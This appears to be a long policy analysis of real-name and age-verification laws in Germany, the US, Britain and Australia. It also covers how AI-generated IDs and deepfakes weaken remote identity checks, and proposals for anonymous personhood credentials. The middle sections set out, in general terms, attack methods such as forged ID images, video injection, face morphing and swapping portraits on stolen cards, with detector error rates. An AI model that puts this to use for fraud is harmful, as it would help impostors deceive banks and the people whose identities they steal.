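In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that anyone who criticises society or the country should do so under a real identity, with an "open visor", according to heise online's *Demolition ball for freedom of speech*. The phrase suggests names visible to readers, which neither Sánchez nor the Greek government has demanded. The Bavarian politicians Markus Söder and Fabian Mehring defended the idea as the only weapon against troll factories and AI-driven disinformation.

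Merz also cited AI when he backed limits on children's access to social media. Reuters' *Germany's Merz joins calls for social media limits for children* (2026) quotes him asking whether society wants platforms to spread artificially generated fake news and films. An age limit is an odd answer to that concern, because it would keep a 13-year-old from seeing a fabricated film but wouldn't stop the adult who made it from posting more.

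Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats (SPD), oppose a real-name rule, and the SPD justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wants anonymity to remain possible in principle. Merz defended the rule again in September and dismissed free-speech objections as an American import, according to *„Bitte komme mir keiner mit Free Speech“, sagt der Kanzler* (2026), an article in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit.

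The constitutional lawyer Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf has suggested a milder system, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hetze im Internet* (2026). Platforms would store each user's real name and address, and a person whose rights a post had violated could demand the writer's name. German courts can already order a platform to give a victim the details it holds about a user, but the platform may hold only a newly created email address.

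German law treats her proposal and Merz's differently. A 2007 rule, now in the country's data protection act for digital services, requires providers to let people use their services anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is technically possible and reasonable. In January 2022, the Federal Court of Justice applied the rule to two people whom Facebook had locked out for using invented names, and decided that Facebook had to let them keep their pseudonyms. But the court also thought it reasonable for Facebook to learn a user's real name at registration, if the user could then hide it from everyone else. Both users had joined before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and the court left open how it would rule on people who joined later.

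A rule that everyone must post under a visible name would therefore contradict the statute, while a rule that platforms must keep users' names on file might not. Parliament could amend the statute, but free expression would still be an obstacle. In a 2009 case about a website where pupils graded their teachers, the same court held that the constitution does not limit free expression to statements that can be attributed to a particular person. Judges have been more willing to accept identity checks that are less directly tied to speech. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German law that makes phone companies register the buyers of prepaid SIM cards. South Korea's Constitutional Court had taken much the same position a few months earlier.

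### The GUARD Act

In the U.S. Congress, the bills closest to an identity requirement concern children. The Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which Josh Hawley introduced with 19 co-sponsors from both parties, would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange with the user. The original bill would have required age checks for users of almost any chatbot, but the Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed it before approving it 22–0 in spring 2026.

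On the day the act took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until its holder proved they were an adult. It would also have to check new users before letting them in and recheck everyone periodically. Ticking a box or entering a birth date would not be enough to prove age.

The bill does not require government ID. A company may accept an identity document, or age information from a bank account, a phone's operating system or an app store, if the bank or store took that information from a document. It may also use "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult". A facial age scan might qualify, and it does not require the user's name. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *GUARD Act* (April 2026), had stricter wording about methods but also allowed alternatives to ID.

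The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, describes the bill's permitted methods as tied to users' real-world identities. That is true of the methods the bill names but overlooks the last, open-ended one. EFF's argument about penalties is stronger. A company could be fined up to $250,000 for each violation, so if its lawyers aren't sure that a prosecutor would consider a face scan reasonable, they may advise it to ask for a passport. EFF also objects that parents could not allow a lonely teenager to practise conversation with an AI companion.

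Another part of the bill deals more directly with AI that passes as human. Companies would have to program chatbots to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not people, and never to claim otherwise. But this duty covers chatbots that companies offer to consumers, so it would probably not apply to a propagandist who runs a bot on a political forum without offering it to anyone.

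### The KIDS Act and "should have known"

The US House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, according to Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The act combines many earlier bills, which treat age checks in different ways.

One part covers websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites would have to use technology that determines whether a visitor is more likely than not to be a minor. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) lets each site choose the technology. It also states that nothing in the section requires anyone to submit government ID, although a site could still choose to accept only that.

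The part on social media has caused more argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators, explains that this part expressly does not require age verification. But some of its duties apply whenever a platform "should have known" that a user was a minor, which a court would probably read as meaning that a reasonably diligent company would have found out. If a girl gives her age as 19 and then posts about her seventh-grade science project, a company that fails to notice might be liable. Critics expect platforms to check everybody's age to avoid such cases.

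They may be right about what cautious companies would do, but a platform could instead give every user the protective settings that the bill requires for minors. It would then not need to check anyone's documents, though it would lose money because the settings limit features that keep people on the site.

The Senate has not passed either bill. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that, in November, senators hoped to attach a child-safety measure to the annual defence bill. The measure would make it easier for victims of sexual exploitation to sue platforms. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January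 2027 will have to start again.

U.S. states have also introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, who works for a technology think tank, considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws and prefers parental controls. Some companies have acted without waiting for a law. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, already requires age checks for anyone who wants to chat, according to a company statement that Mollenkamp quoted.

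### Britain and Australia

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has required services that carry pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts photo ID, face-based age estimates, credit cards, bank records and checks by mobile phone companies, so adults have to show a passport only if a site offers no other method.

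The act also requires the largest services to offer adults in Britain a way to verify their identity, and to let users filter out everyone who has not done so. These duties apply to a service only after Ofcom has put it on a register. As with the separate boards that South Korea's Constitutional Court suggested in 2021, people can stay anonymous if they accept a smaller audience. How well the system works against bots depends on the check, and the act lets platforms use any kind of process, with or without documents. A "verified" user may have shown a passport on one platform but only supplied a phone number that cost ten cents on another.

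Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million (about US$32 million). The law bars platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. This is a stronger protection than the clause in the KIDS Act, which does not require ID but still lets websites demand it.

| Measure | Who has to pass a check | Is government ID required? | Status in December 2026 |
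|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez's plan | Everyone with a social media account | Yes, through the wallet | Proposal |
| GUARD Act | Everyone who uses an AI companion | No, other methods allowed | Approved in committee, no vote by the full Senate |
| KIDS Act, adult sites | Every visitor | No, the site chooses | Passed by the House only |
| KIDS Act, social media | Nobody explicitly | No, but platforms may decide to check | Passed by the House only |
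| Online Safety Act | People seeking certain harmful material | No, other methods allowed | In force |
| Australia's age limit | Account holders, by whatever steps are reasonable | No, and it may not be the only option | In force |

### Anonymous leaflets and adult websites

Two US Supreme Court decisions show how far an American law of this kind could go. The older one, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to show its author's name and address, and fined her $100.

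The court struck down the law, which applied even to truthful leaflets, by seven votes to two. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, whether she fears retaliation or simply wants privacy. Ohio had argued that names help voters judge a leaflet and help the state catch liars. The court replied that readers learn very little from the name of a private citizen they have never heard of, and that Ohio already had laws against false statements.

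The government could argue that a modern real-name law is different because McIntyre had to identify herself to her readers, whereas someone using a traceable pseudonym is identified only to a platform. The court also accepted in *McIntyre* that a narrower identification rule might be constitutional. But in 2002 it struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit from the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. Registering took away their anonymity even if they never gave their names on the doorstep. A general duty to register before posting would face the same objection and affect far more people.

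In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The websites may use government ID or records of transactions, such as a mortgage or a job. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and so may ask for proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much more speech than necessary. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, because adults had a right to see the material and the law made them identify themselves to do so.

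*Paxton* supports the KIDS Act's provisions on adult sites, which closely resemble the Texas law. It offers less support for the GUARD Act, since most of what people discuss with a companion is lawful speech for a reader of any age, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to material that isn't obscene. It would offer the least support for a real-name law for comments, because the Texas law restricted viewing material that the state had a recognised power to keep from some people, while McIntyre wanted to speak and the state had no power to silence her at any age.

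The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American platform can require its users to show passports. South Korean portals likewise kept checking their members' identities after the real-name law ended.

### Would names make people accountable?

Brosius-Gersdorf's proposal would give victims of defamation somebody to sue without letting the public see anyone's name.

Opponents reply that the police already know, or could easily find out, who many offenders are. Heise cites an analysis of Twitter in 2021, in which 99 percent of the people behind hateful messages were identifiable, though not necessarily because they used their real names in public. A phone number held by the company can also identify a person. The security consultant Manuel Atug adds that German authorities lack the staff and expertise to prosecute many offences that people commit under their own names. If so,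 a real-name rule would identify more suspects for authorities that already can't handle the ones they have.

Heise also argues against checking the peaceful majority, citing a Swiss study in which 5 percent of users wrote 78 percent of hateful comments. The finding could equally support a check. Banning those few users would help a great deal, but only if they could not return under another name. A limit of one account per person would prevent them from returning, and the site could enforce it without knowing anyone's name.

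None of the measures in the table contains such a limit, which weakens the claim that they would reduce the number of fake accounts. A wallet requirement would at least force a bot operator to find real people, though he might need only a few. The age checks would do little to stop him, because he can pass them himself or hire an adult who can, and the same adult can pass repeatedly. The GUARD Act's checks apply to people who talk to chatbots, and the British checks apply mostly to people who want to view something, so neither affects what a bot posts. Even in Australia, where the check applies to accounts, a bot that posts about topics such as mortgages will appear to be over 16.

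Age checks are a more direct remedy for child protection, because the user's age is the fact that matters. Asking users to type a birth date stops only children who answer honestly. Children can also get around checks by borrowing a parent's phone or using a VPN, and some face-based checks can be fooled. Supporters reply that shops still ask for ID before selling alcohol, even though some teenagers get it anyway. That reply is fair when the check burdens adults little, as when a shop assistant glances at a licence and hands it back.

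### Who loses access, and who keeps the records

Some adults have nothing they can use to prove their identity or age online. EFF points out that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation counted about 5.6 million households without a bank account in 2023, which supports the second claim. The groups overlap because people need identification to open an account. An elderly woman who has stopped driving and never had a passport may have neither a valid document nor a credit card.

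Allowing several methods, as Britain does, excludes fewer people. The woman could let a camera estimate her age, and it is unlikely to judge her to be under 18. Face estimates work worst for adults who are barely over the limit, so a 19-year-old without papers may have no good option. Sánchez's plan would exclude more people because it would accept only the wallet. It would leave out people who have no suitable phone and people who cannot get a credential from any state, such as undocumented migrants. Each additional method would admit more of these people but also create another way to cheat.

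Johannes Schätzl, the SPD's spokesman on digital policy, calls anonymity vital for whistleblowers and people in personal crises, and Reuter (2026) argues in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie* that a real-name rule would threaten several fundamental rights. Mitsotakis argues the opposite, that identification would protect journalists and activists from the anonymous accounts that attack them. Both descriptions are accurate, sometimes of the same person, since a reporter may want to identify a man who threatens her and also keep her source anonymous.

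Spain's proposal would unmask people only "in case of a crime". But the authorities have to trace a writer before a court can decide whether a crime took place. South Korean prosecutors suspected a crime when they identified the blogger Minerva, whom a court later acquitted. Requiring a judge's approval before the authorities unmask a writer would protect more people than requiring only that they suspect a crime.

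Critics also fear function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The American bills offer some protection. Under the KIDS Act, an adult site may not keep data from an age check beyond what the check strictly needs. The GUARD Act forbids companies to sell or share such data but lets them keep it as long as they reasonably need it to "maintain compliance with this Act". Because a company faces a penalty of $250,000 for each violation, it has a good reason to keep the data as proof that it complied. Stored data can also be stolen, as happened when thieves took images of ID documents that Discord users had sent to prove their age.

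A government can also extend an existing system, as South Korea's did in 2009 when it applied the real-name law to smaller websites. Greek officials have discussed the age limit and the end of anonymity together, and Papastergiou treated them as related problems in an interview with To Vima. Once all Greek adults have proved their ages with a state app, asking for their names as well will be a smaller step.

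The expansion isn't inevitable. After criticism, American senators narrowed the GUARD Act from nearly all chatbots to companion chatbots, and South Korea's ministry backed away from compulsory face scans. What the first check reveals also matters. A site that receives only confirmation that a visitor is over 18 has no name to hand over when the law changes. The German Social Democrats expect the EU wallet to offer something similar from 2027, letting users show platforms that they are real people without giving their whole identity to everyone.

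## Whether AI can defeat identity checks

Most identity and age checks proposed in the United States and Europe would happen remotely, with users showing an ID card or their face to a phone camera. AI can now produce convincing images of both. How much this weakens a check depends on what else the check relies on.

Suppose a woman opens a bank account through an app. She photographs her driving licence and records a short video of her face. Software examines the licence for signs of forgery, compares its portrait with her face, and runs a liveness check to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. The bank may also look her up in a government or commercial database and text a code to her phone. A website that needs only her age may check only her face.

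### Fake documents

From about 2021 to 2024, the website OnlyFake sold made-to-order pictures of passports and driving licences. Customers could choose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of a card lying on a table. The site offered licences for all 50 US states, passports for about 56 other countries, and packages of up to 1,000 documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged IDs, puts the price at roughly $15 per document. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site produced at least 10,000 documents, which let people get around identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in early 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

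AI may have done little of the work at OnlyFake, although the site advertised its "neural networks". Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suspects that the site mostly used ordinary editing software to put new names and portraits into ready-made templates. Vinogradov also gave ten image generators a clean template and asked them to make it look like a photograph of a real card. They kept the layout and colours but smoothed out the security patterns and distorted the tiny lettering. When asked to draw a California licence from scratch, several generators added bears. Vinogradov judged the results by eye and measured no error rates, and newer generators may do better. A site that accepts blurred photos also can't use flaws in tiny lettering to spot fakes.

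Das and colleagues measured how well software spots such fakes. They designed 140 false ID cards with AI editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each one with four devices. They then tested whether nine publicly available detectors, including general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, could distinguish these photos from 136 pictures of genuine cards. At its default setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash let through 24 percent of the fakes, the smallest share of the nine, and rejected 18 percent of the genuine cards. When adjusted to let through only 1 percent of the fakes, every detector rejected at least 73 percent of the genuine cards. The sample was small, and the OpenAI and Google models dated from 2025, but none of the nine was close to usable on its own.

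A forger who uploads a digitally altered image of an ID avoids the traces that printing a fake would leave for a detector to find. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of invented ID cards, some of them digitally altered. When leading detectors were set to wrongly flag about 10 percent of the unaltered cards, they missed close to half of the altered ones.

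Some scripts are harder for AI to fake than others. Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to edit the text on an ID card with AI. The tools wrote 98 percent of the English fields correctly, but only 12 percent of the Chinese and 6 percent of the Bengali. A forger can still type the characters with ordinary software, so these errors mainly stop people who rely on AI alone.

Commercial document checkers vary widely in accuracy. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven anonymised products on genuine Maryland and California cards and on fakes from a federal investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine cards. One rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine cards but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. Another rejected more than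 97 percent of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10 percent of fakes.

Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that the company's system, the best in the DHS test, accepted 0.88 percent of the fake cards and refused 3.15 percent of the genuine ones. Microblink has an interest in publicising this, but the figures come from the test and fit Biometric Update's description of the winner. The test covered forged cards in general, so it does not show whether AI-made ones are harder to catch.

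### Matching a face to a card

Comparing two faces is the most reliable part of a remote check, as long as the impostor shows his own face. DHS tested 16 face-matching systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum requirements, while at least three others had trouble with honest users or with look-alikes. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the card, and that only seven systems kept such errors acceptably low. One vendor counted only 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts.

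A deepfake gets past an accurate face matcher by showing it the victim's face. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes a system that accepts a user as the rightful owner of a document if the user's face matches the document's portrait and the liveness check succeeds. An attacker who has the document can use its portrait to generate a moving face in real time. That face will match the portrait, so the liveness check is the only remaining obstacle.

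The attacker can also change the card instead of the face. If he puts his own portrait on a stolen licence, he can pass both the face match and the liveness check with his own face. Only an inspection of the document, or a comparison with the portrait in the issuing agency's records, can expose him. Das and colleagues describe a variation called morphing, in which a forger blends two people's faces into one portrait that matches either of them.

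### Liveness checks

An attacker can use a false face in a remote identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera a mask, a photo or a screen. In an injection attack, he sends the verification software other video in place of the camera's output. Injected video lacks the telltale ripples and reflections that a camera tends to record when it films a screen.

In July 2025, some British Discord users passed a face-based age check by showing the camera the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*. They used the game's photo mode to change his expression as the check instructed. Because the software only estimated age, this presentation attack did not require impersonating a specific person, and thousands of teenagers could use the same adult-looking face.

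DHS also tested 18 liveness products against presentation attacks. Six were active, so the user had to do something such as turn her head, and 12 were passive, so the software only analysed the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active products met the required limit on accepted attacks, but only one passive product did. The passive one, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5 percent of honest users and took 2.3 seconds. One active product stopped every attack but refused about 6 percent of honest users.

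Injection has to be tested differently. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) used two freely available face-swapping programs to inject live video into their own liveness system. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, including 72 attacks in which the software replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's. The system prompted each person to sit still for two seconds and then perform several random gestures, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye.

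The system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. The gestures made attacks easier to detect. While people sat still, the detector scored a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session 88 percent of the time. Averaged over the gestures, the figure was 99 percent. But covering part of the face made one of the two face-swap programs harder to detect than sitting still did. This may be because that program has a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face, but the researchers never ran it with the feature off.

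Attackers also took about a second longer to complete a gesture, partly because their computer had to generate the face. Faster hardware may remove this clue. The study included only 72 attacks, so the real rate at which attacks are accepted could be close to 10 percent. It also left out sessions that ran out of time, so honest users may have failed more often than reported. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that live deepfakes already pass any video check.

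### Records and phone numbers

An AI-made licence for an invented person will fail if the website can check with the licensing agency that the licence exists. AI cannot add a record to the agency's database, except by helping someone hack it. The check is less effective against stolen identities, because a forger can use a real person's details, which leaks such as South Korea's in 2011 have made easy to find. Many private websites also lack access to the right database.

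AI needs access to a phone number to receive a text-message code, but operators can often buy this access for a few cents. AI can also write a plausible message, or imitate a familiar voice, to persuade a victim to read out the code.

### A million applicants

Error rates of a few percent can sound small until one applies them to a large website. Suppose a million people apply for accounts, and 2 percent of the applications use fake documents. That makes 20,000 fakes and 980,000 honest applicants. Two of the document checkers in the DHS test would give these results:

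| System | Fakes accepted | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink (accepts 0.88% of fakes, refuses 3.15% of genuine cards) | 176 | 30,870 |
| The more lenient system (13.8% and 0.6%) | 2,760 | 5,880 |

The stricter system stops 2,584 more fakes but also refuses 24,990 more honest people. About three in five of the applicants it refuses are honest. If only one application in a thousand were fake, the same system would refuse about 31,500 honest people to stop 991 fakes, and 97 percent of the applicants it refused would be honest.

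AI can get more fakes past a check without making any single fake more convincing. If cheap forgeries raised the fake share from 2 to 20 percent, Microblink's system would admit 1,760 fakes at the same error rates. An attacker can also keep trying. At an acceptance rate of 0.88 percent, a fake gets through about once in 114 attempts, which would cost about $1,700 at OnlyFake's price. With the more lenient system, it would take about seven attempts and $110. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are unlimited. A limit would help, but an honest person who took a bad photo also needs a second try.

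A second stage sharply reduces the number of fakes that get through if its errors are unrelated to the first stage's. If every fraudster who passed Microblink's document check also had to beat Paravision's liveness check with a false face, only about three of the 20,000 would get through. The two stages together would refuse about 35,600 honest people. But the second stage doesn't help against a fraudster who puts his own portrait on the card, because he can show the liveness check his real face.

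### Bank accounts and digital certificates

In 2025 a Dutchman opened dozens of accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. He took some of the documents from social media and got others by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking interested people for ID. He then altered pictures of his own face to look like the documents' owners, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The documents belonged to real people, so checking them against official records would probably not have stopped him.

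The scheme was discovered when one application combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced the perpetrator to two and a half years in prison. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that the number of accounts had risen to 47 by then, and that criminals had used some of them for scams in which they posed as bank staff. iProov (2026), which sells liveness checks, adds that investigators found chats in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security.

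In August 2026, police in Spain arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates. These certificates let holders log in to services and sign documents with legal effect, so a single success could have given him access to many services. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) says he used deepfake software and forged documents, with a lighting rig to imitate the documents' security features. His face-changing software failed for a moment during live video, and his real face appeared on camera. He also had more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities, which would have helped him pass checks that rely on a phone number. In Brazil, criminals have used victims' photos and personal data to make deepfakes and open accounts at digital banks, according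 to Diário do Nordeste's *Conheça golpe com 'deepfake' que burla biometria facial e abre contas falsas* (2026).

Crude mistakes exposed the Dutch and Spanish suspects. More careful fraudsters may have succeeded unnoticed, so these cases show that the attacks happen but not how often they work.

Figures from companies that sell identity checks don't show how often AI defeats those checks. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites Entrust, which sells protection against deepfakes, as reporting that deepfake detections rose 165 percent in a year. Entrust can count only the attacks it catches, so the figure leaves out those that succeeded. The number could have risen because criminals made more attempts, because Entrust had more customers, or because its detector improved.

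### Checks that a real person passes

An operator doesn't need a forgery if he can borrow real people's accounts, as Druking did, or rent them. He can also trick a victim into passing the check for him. NIST, the US standards institute, lists this as a threat to identity checks and gives the example of a job seeker who sends identity documents to a fake employer. The fraudster who advertised a flat in Amsterdam used the same trick, but still had to fake the faces.

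People also use stolen identities for longer deceptions. The U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted a Ukrainian man named Didenko for his part in a scheme that used identities stolen from Americans to earn money for North Korean IT workers. The person who did the job was not the person whose identity the employer had checked. In May 2024, the department seized Upworksell.com, a website connected with the scheme.

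An AI agent can run a verified user's whole account, so the user no longer has to paste in a chatbot's text. Once the user has passed a face scan and logged in, the agent can read the forum through the user's browser and write the replies.

Repeated face scans would interrupt an AI agent only when its owner was not there to complete them. A ban on agents would also affect people with legitimate reasons to use one, such as a man with a motor disability who dictates his words and has software do the clicking.

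Limits on activity would have slowed Druking's clicks, and they are more useful here too. An agent that posts every two minutes writes 720 comments a day, so 100 willing owners could produce 72,000. If the site allowed each person one account and 20 comments a day, the same owners could produce at most 2,000.

### What better checks cost the user

The best protection against fake cards is to read the chip in a passport or modern identity card. The chip holds the owner's details and portrait, and a digital signature that the issuing government made with a secret key. If a forger changes even one letter of the name, the signature no longer matches, and an image generator cannot produce a new one without the key. A website can also compare the user's face with the portrait on the chip, which a thief cannot replace with his own without invalidating the signature.

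The signature proves that the data is genuine, but not who is holding the document. A thief with a real passport might still use a deepfake of its owner. Das and colleagues also warn of relay attacks, in which a fraudster passes messages between the website and a genuine chip somewhere else. Honest users need a phone that can read the chip and a document that has one, which most American driving licences do not.

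Device attestation makes it harder to replace the camera's output with injected video. The phone's hardware signs a statement that the phone and the app are unmodified. Researchers are also studying other ways to detect injection. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) concerns ways to recognise software that imitates a camera, and *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the phone's small movements while someone takes a selfie. If attestation works, the attacker has to hold a mask or a screen in front of a real camera, and the best products in the DHS test stopped nearly all of those attacks. But attestation can lock out people with old phones, alternative operating systems or only a desktop computer, and it gives phone makers some control over who can use a website.

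A site can also ask for a short video of the user tilting the card, so that software can check whether the hologram changes as it should. Vinogradov notes that Singapore's financial regulator recommends this. The lighting rig in the Spanish case suggests that forgers have started to prepare for it. The test takes longer and may be hard for someone with shaky hands.

Meeting the applicant in person removes the deepfake problem almost entirely. A clerk can compare the card with the applicant's face, feel the raised print and check the card under ultraviolet light. But clerks differ in skill, and some take bribes. The applicant may also have to take a morning off work or travel a long way, which is reasonable once every ten years for a credential she can use everywhere, but hardly reasonable for each forum she joins.

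Official standards have begun to address these attacks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets requirements for three levels of assurance, so that a low-risk service can ask for less proof than a tax office. NIST says the revision added controls against injected video and deepfakes. According to iProov (2025), which sells tests for presentation attacks, an organisation at the middle level must run such tests and look for signs of AI-made content if it reviews an applicant's pictures afterwards instead of live. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the industry group behind passkeys, gives document checkers common definitions of fraud and error rates. These definitions should make vendors' claims easier to compare, but a product that meets a standard today may fail against newer face-swapping software.

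### Which designs AI weakens most

AI is most effective against checks that rely on how a single picture looks, such as an uploaded photo of an ID card that isn't looked up in a database. Face-based age estimates are similarly vulnerable because the attacker doesn't have to resemble a particular person. Requiring a still selfie along with the card photo gave ABN AMRO little protection. Live video with random gestures is harder to beat, though this advantage depends on vendors keeping up with attackers' software. Making these video checks stricter also turns away more honest people.

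A credential that uses a secret key stored in a chip or phone is least affected by AI, particularly if its owner enrolled in person. When the owner logs in, the website checks a signature made with the key, so there is no picture for AI to fake. The risk shifts to enrolment, because anyone who deceives the issuer once gets a credential that every website will trust. The Spanish suspect was allegedly trying to do this. Issuers therefore have reason to spend much more on checking each applicant than a forum could.

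Even this design has a limited effect against bots, because a person who willingly lends an account to an AI agent can enrol in person, use a genuine chip and sign every login.

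## Proving personhood without giving a name

A forum can stop one man from running fifty accounts without learning his name, as long as it can verify that each new user is a person and has no account there already. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed a "personhood credential" that would prove those two facts and nothing else. Cryptographers had described anonymous credentials since the 1980s, but AI made the idea more urgent. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded World, the largest project of this kind, but the paper endorses no particular system.

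### One credential each, and no trail

Adler and colleagues set two requirements. The first is a limit on credentials. An issuer may give each eligible person only one, so it has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. Credentials must also expire, or holders must prove themselves again from time to time, so that stolen and sold ones stop working. The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The user has a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can connect these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

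The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography. Most other tests of humanity rely on something that software can imitate or an attacker can buy. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in one version of Google's CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. Charging for accounts keeps out poor users but not profitable scammers, who can pay the fee.

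### From enrolment to a site-specific code

Suppose Ana wants to join a forum on local politics. A personhood credential could work as follows, though designs differ in detail.

1. Ana enrols with an issuer, such as a registry office. She shows that she is a real person, and the office checks that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone generates a long random number, the secret *s*, which never leaves it. The phone sends the office only a fingerprint of *s*, calculated with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The office adds the fingerprint to a public list.
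3. When Ana joins the forum, her phone computes a code from the secret and the forum's address: code = F(*s*, address). F is also a one-way function.
4. The phone sends the forum this code with a zero-knowledge proof of two facts: that the fingerprint of *s* is on the office's list, and that the code comes from the same *s* and the forum's own address. The forum learns neither *s* nor which fingerprint is Ana's.

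A person can prove that they know a number without revealing it. A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows the basic idea. Ana has a secret number s and everybody knows a number g. Her fingerprint is y = gˢ, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from y to s. Ana picks a fresh random number r and sends t = gʳ. The forum replies with a random number c. Ana sends z = r + cs, and the forum checks that gᶻ = t × yᶜ. The two sides match because both equal g raised to the power r + cs.

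An impostor who guesses c in advance can choose a t that works for that guess, but not for any other value of c. Anyone who could answer two values, c₁ and c₂, for the same t could calculate the secret s as (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (c₁ − c₂), and so would already know it. The forum learns nothing about s, because the random r hides it. Anyone could even fake a record of the exchange by choosing c and z first and working out a matching t. A personhood proof must also hide which y on the list belongs to Ana.

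### Ana at two sites

If Ana tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone will compute the same code, because neither the secret nor the address has changed. The forum will find the code in its records and reject the new account. It can also ban her by blocking the code, which prevents her from returning under a new screen name. A site could allow each person three accounts by adding a number from one to three to the calculation, which would give Ana three codes that the site could not link to each other.

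Ana also joins a support group for people with epilepsy. Its web address is different, so her code there looks unrelated to her code at the forum. If the two sites compare their records, they find no match. With South Korea's connecting information, by contrast, a person has the same code at every service.

The registry office knows when Ana enrolled. It is not involved when she visits the sites, and if a site sent it her code, the office could not trace the code to her without her secret, *s*. This protection depends on her phone choosing the secret. If the office assigned it, as China's state platform assigns each person's internet number, the office could compute Ana's code for any site. A secret derived from her ID number would be nearly as bad, since the office could try every number on its register.

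Even with the credential, the two sites may be able to tell that she is the same person if they see the same internet address or browser settings, or if she gives both the same email address. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't prevent such tracking.

A credential also can't show who wrote its holder's posts, and the holder may let an AI agent use her account. Adler and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could let an agent trade only if a credential holder backed it, and suspend that holder if the agent cheated.

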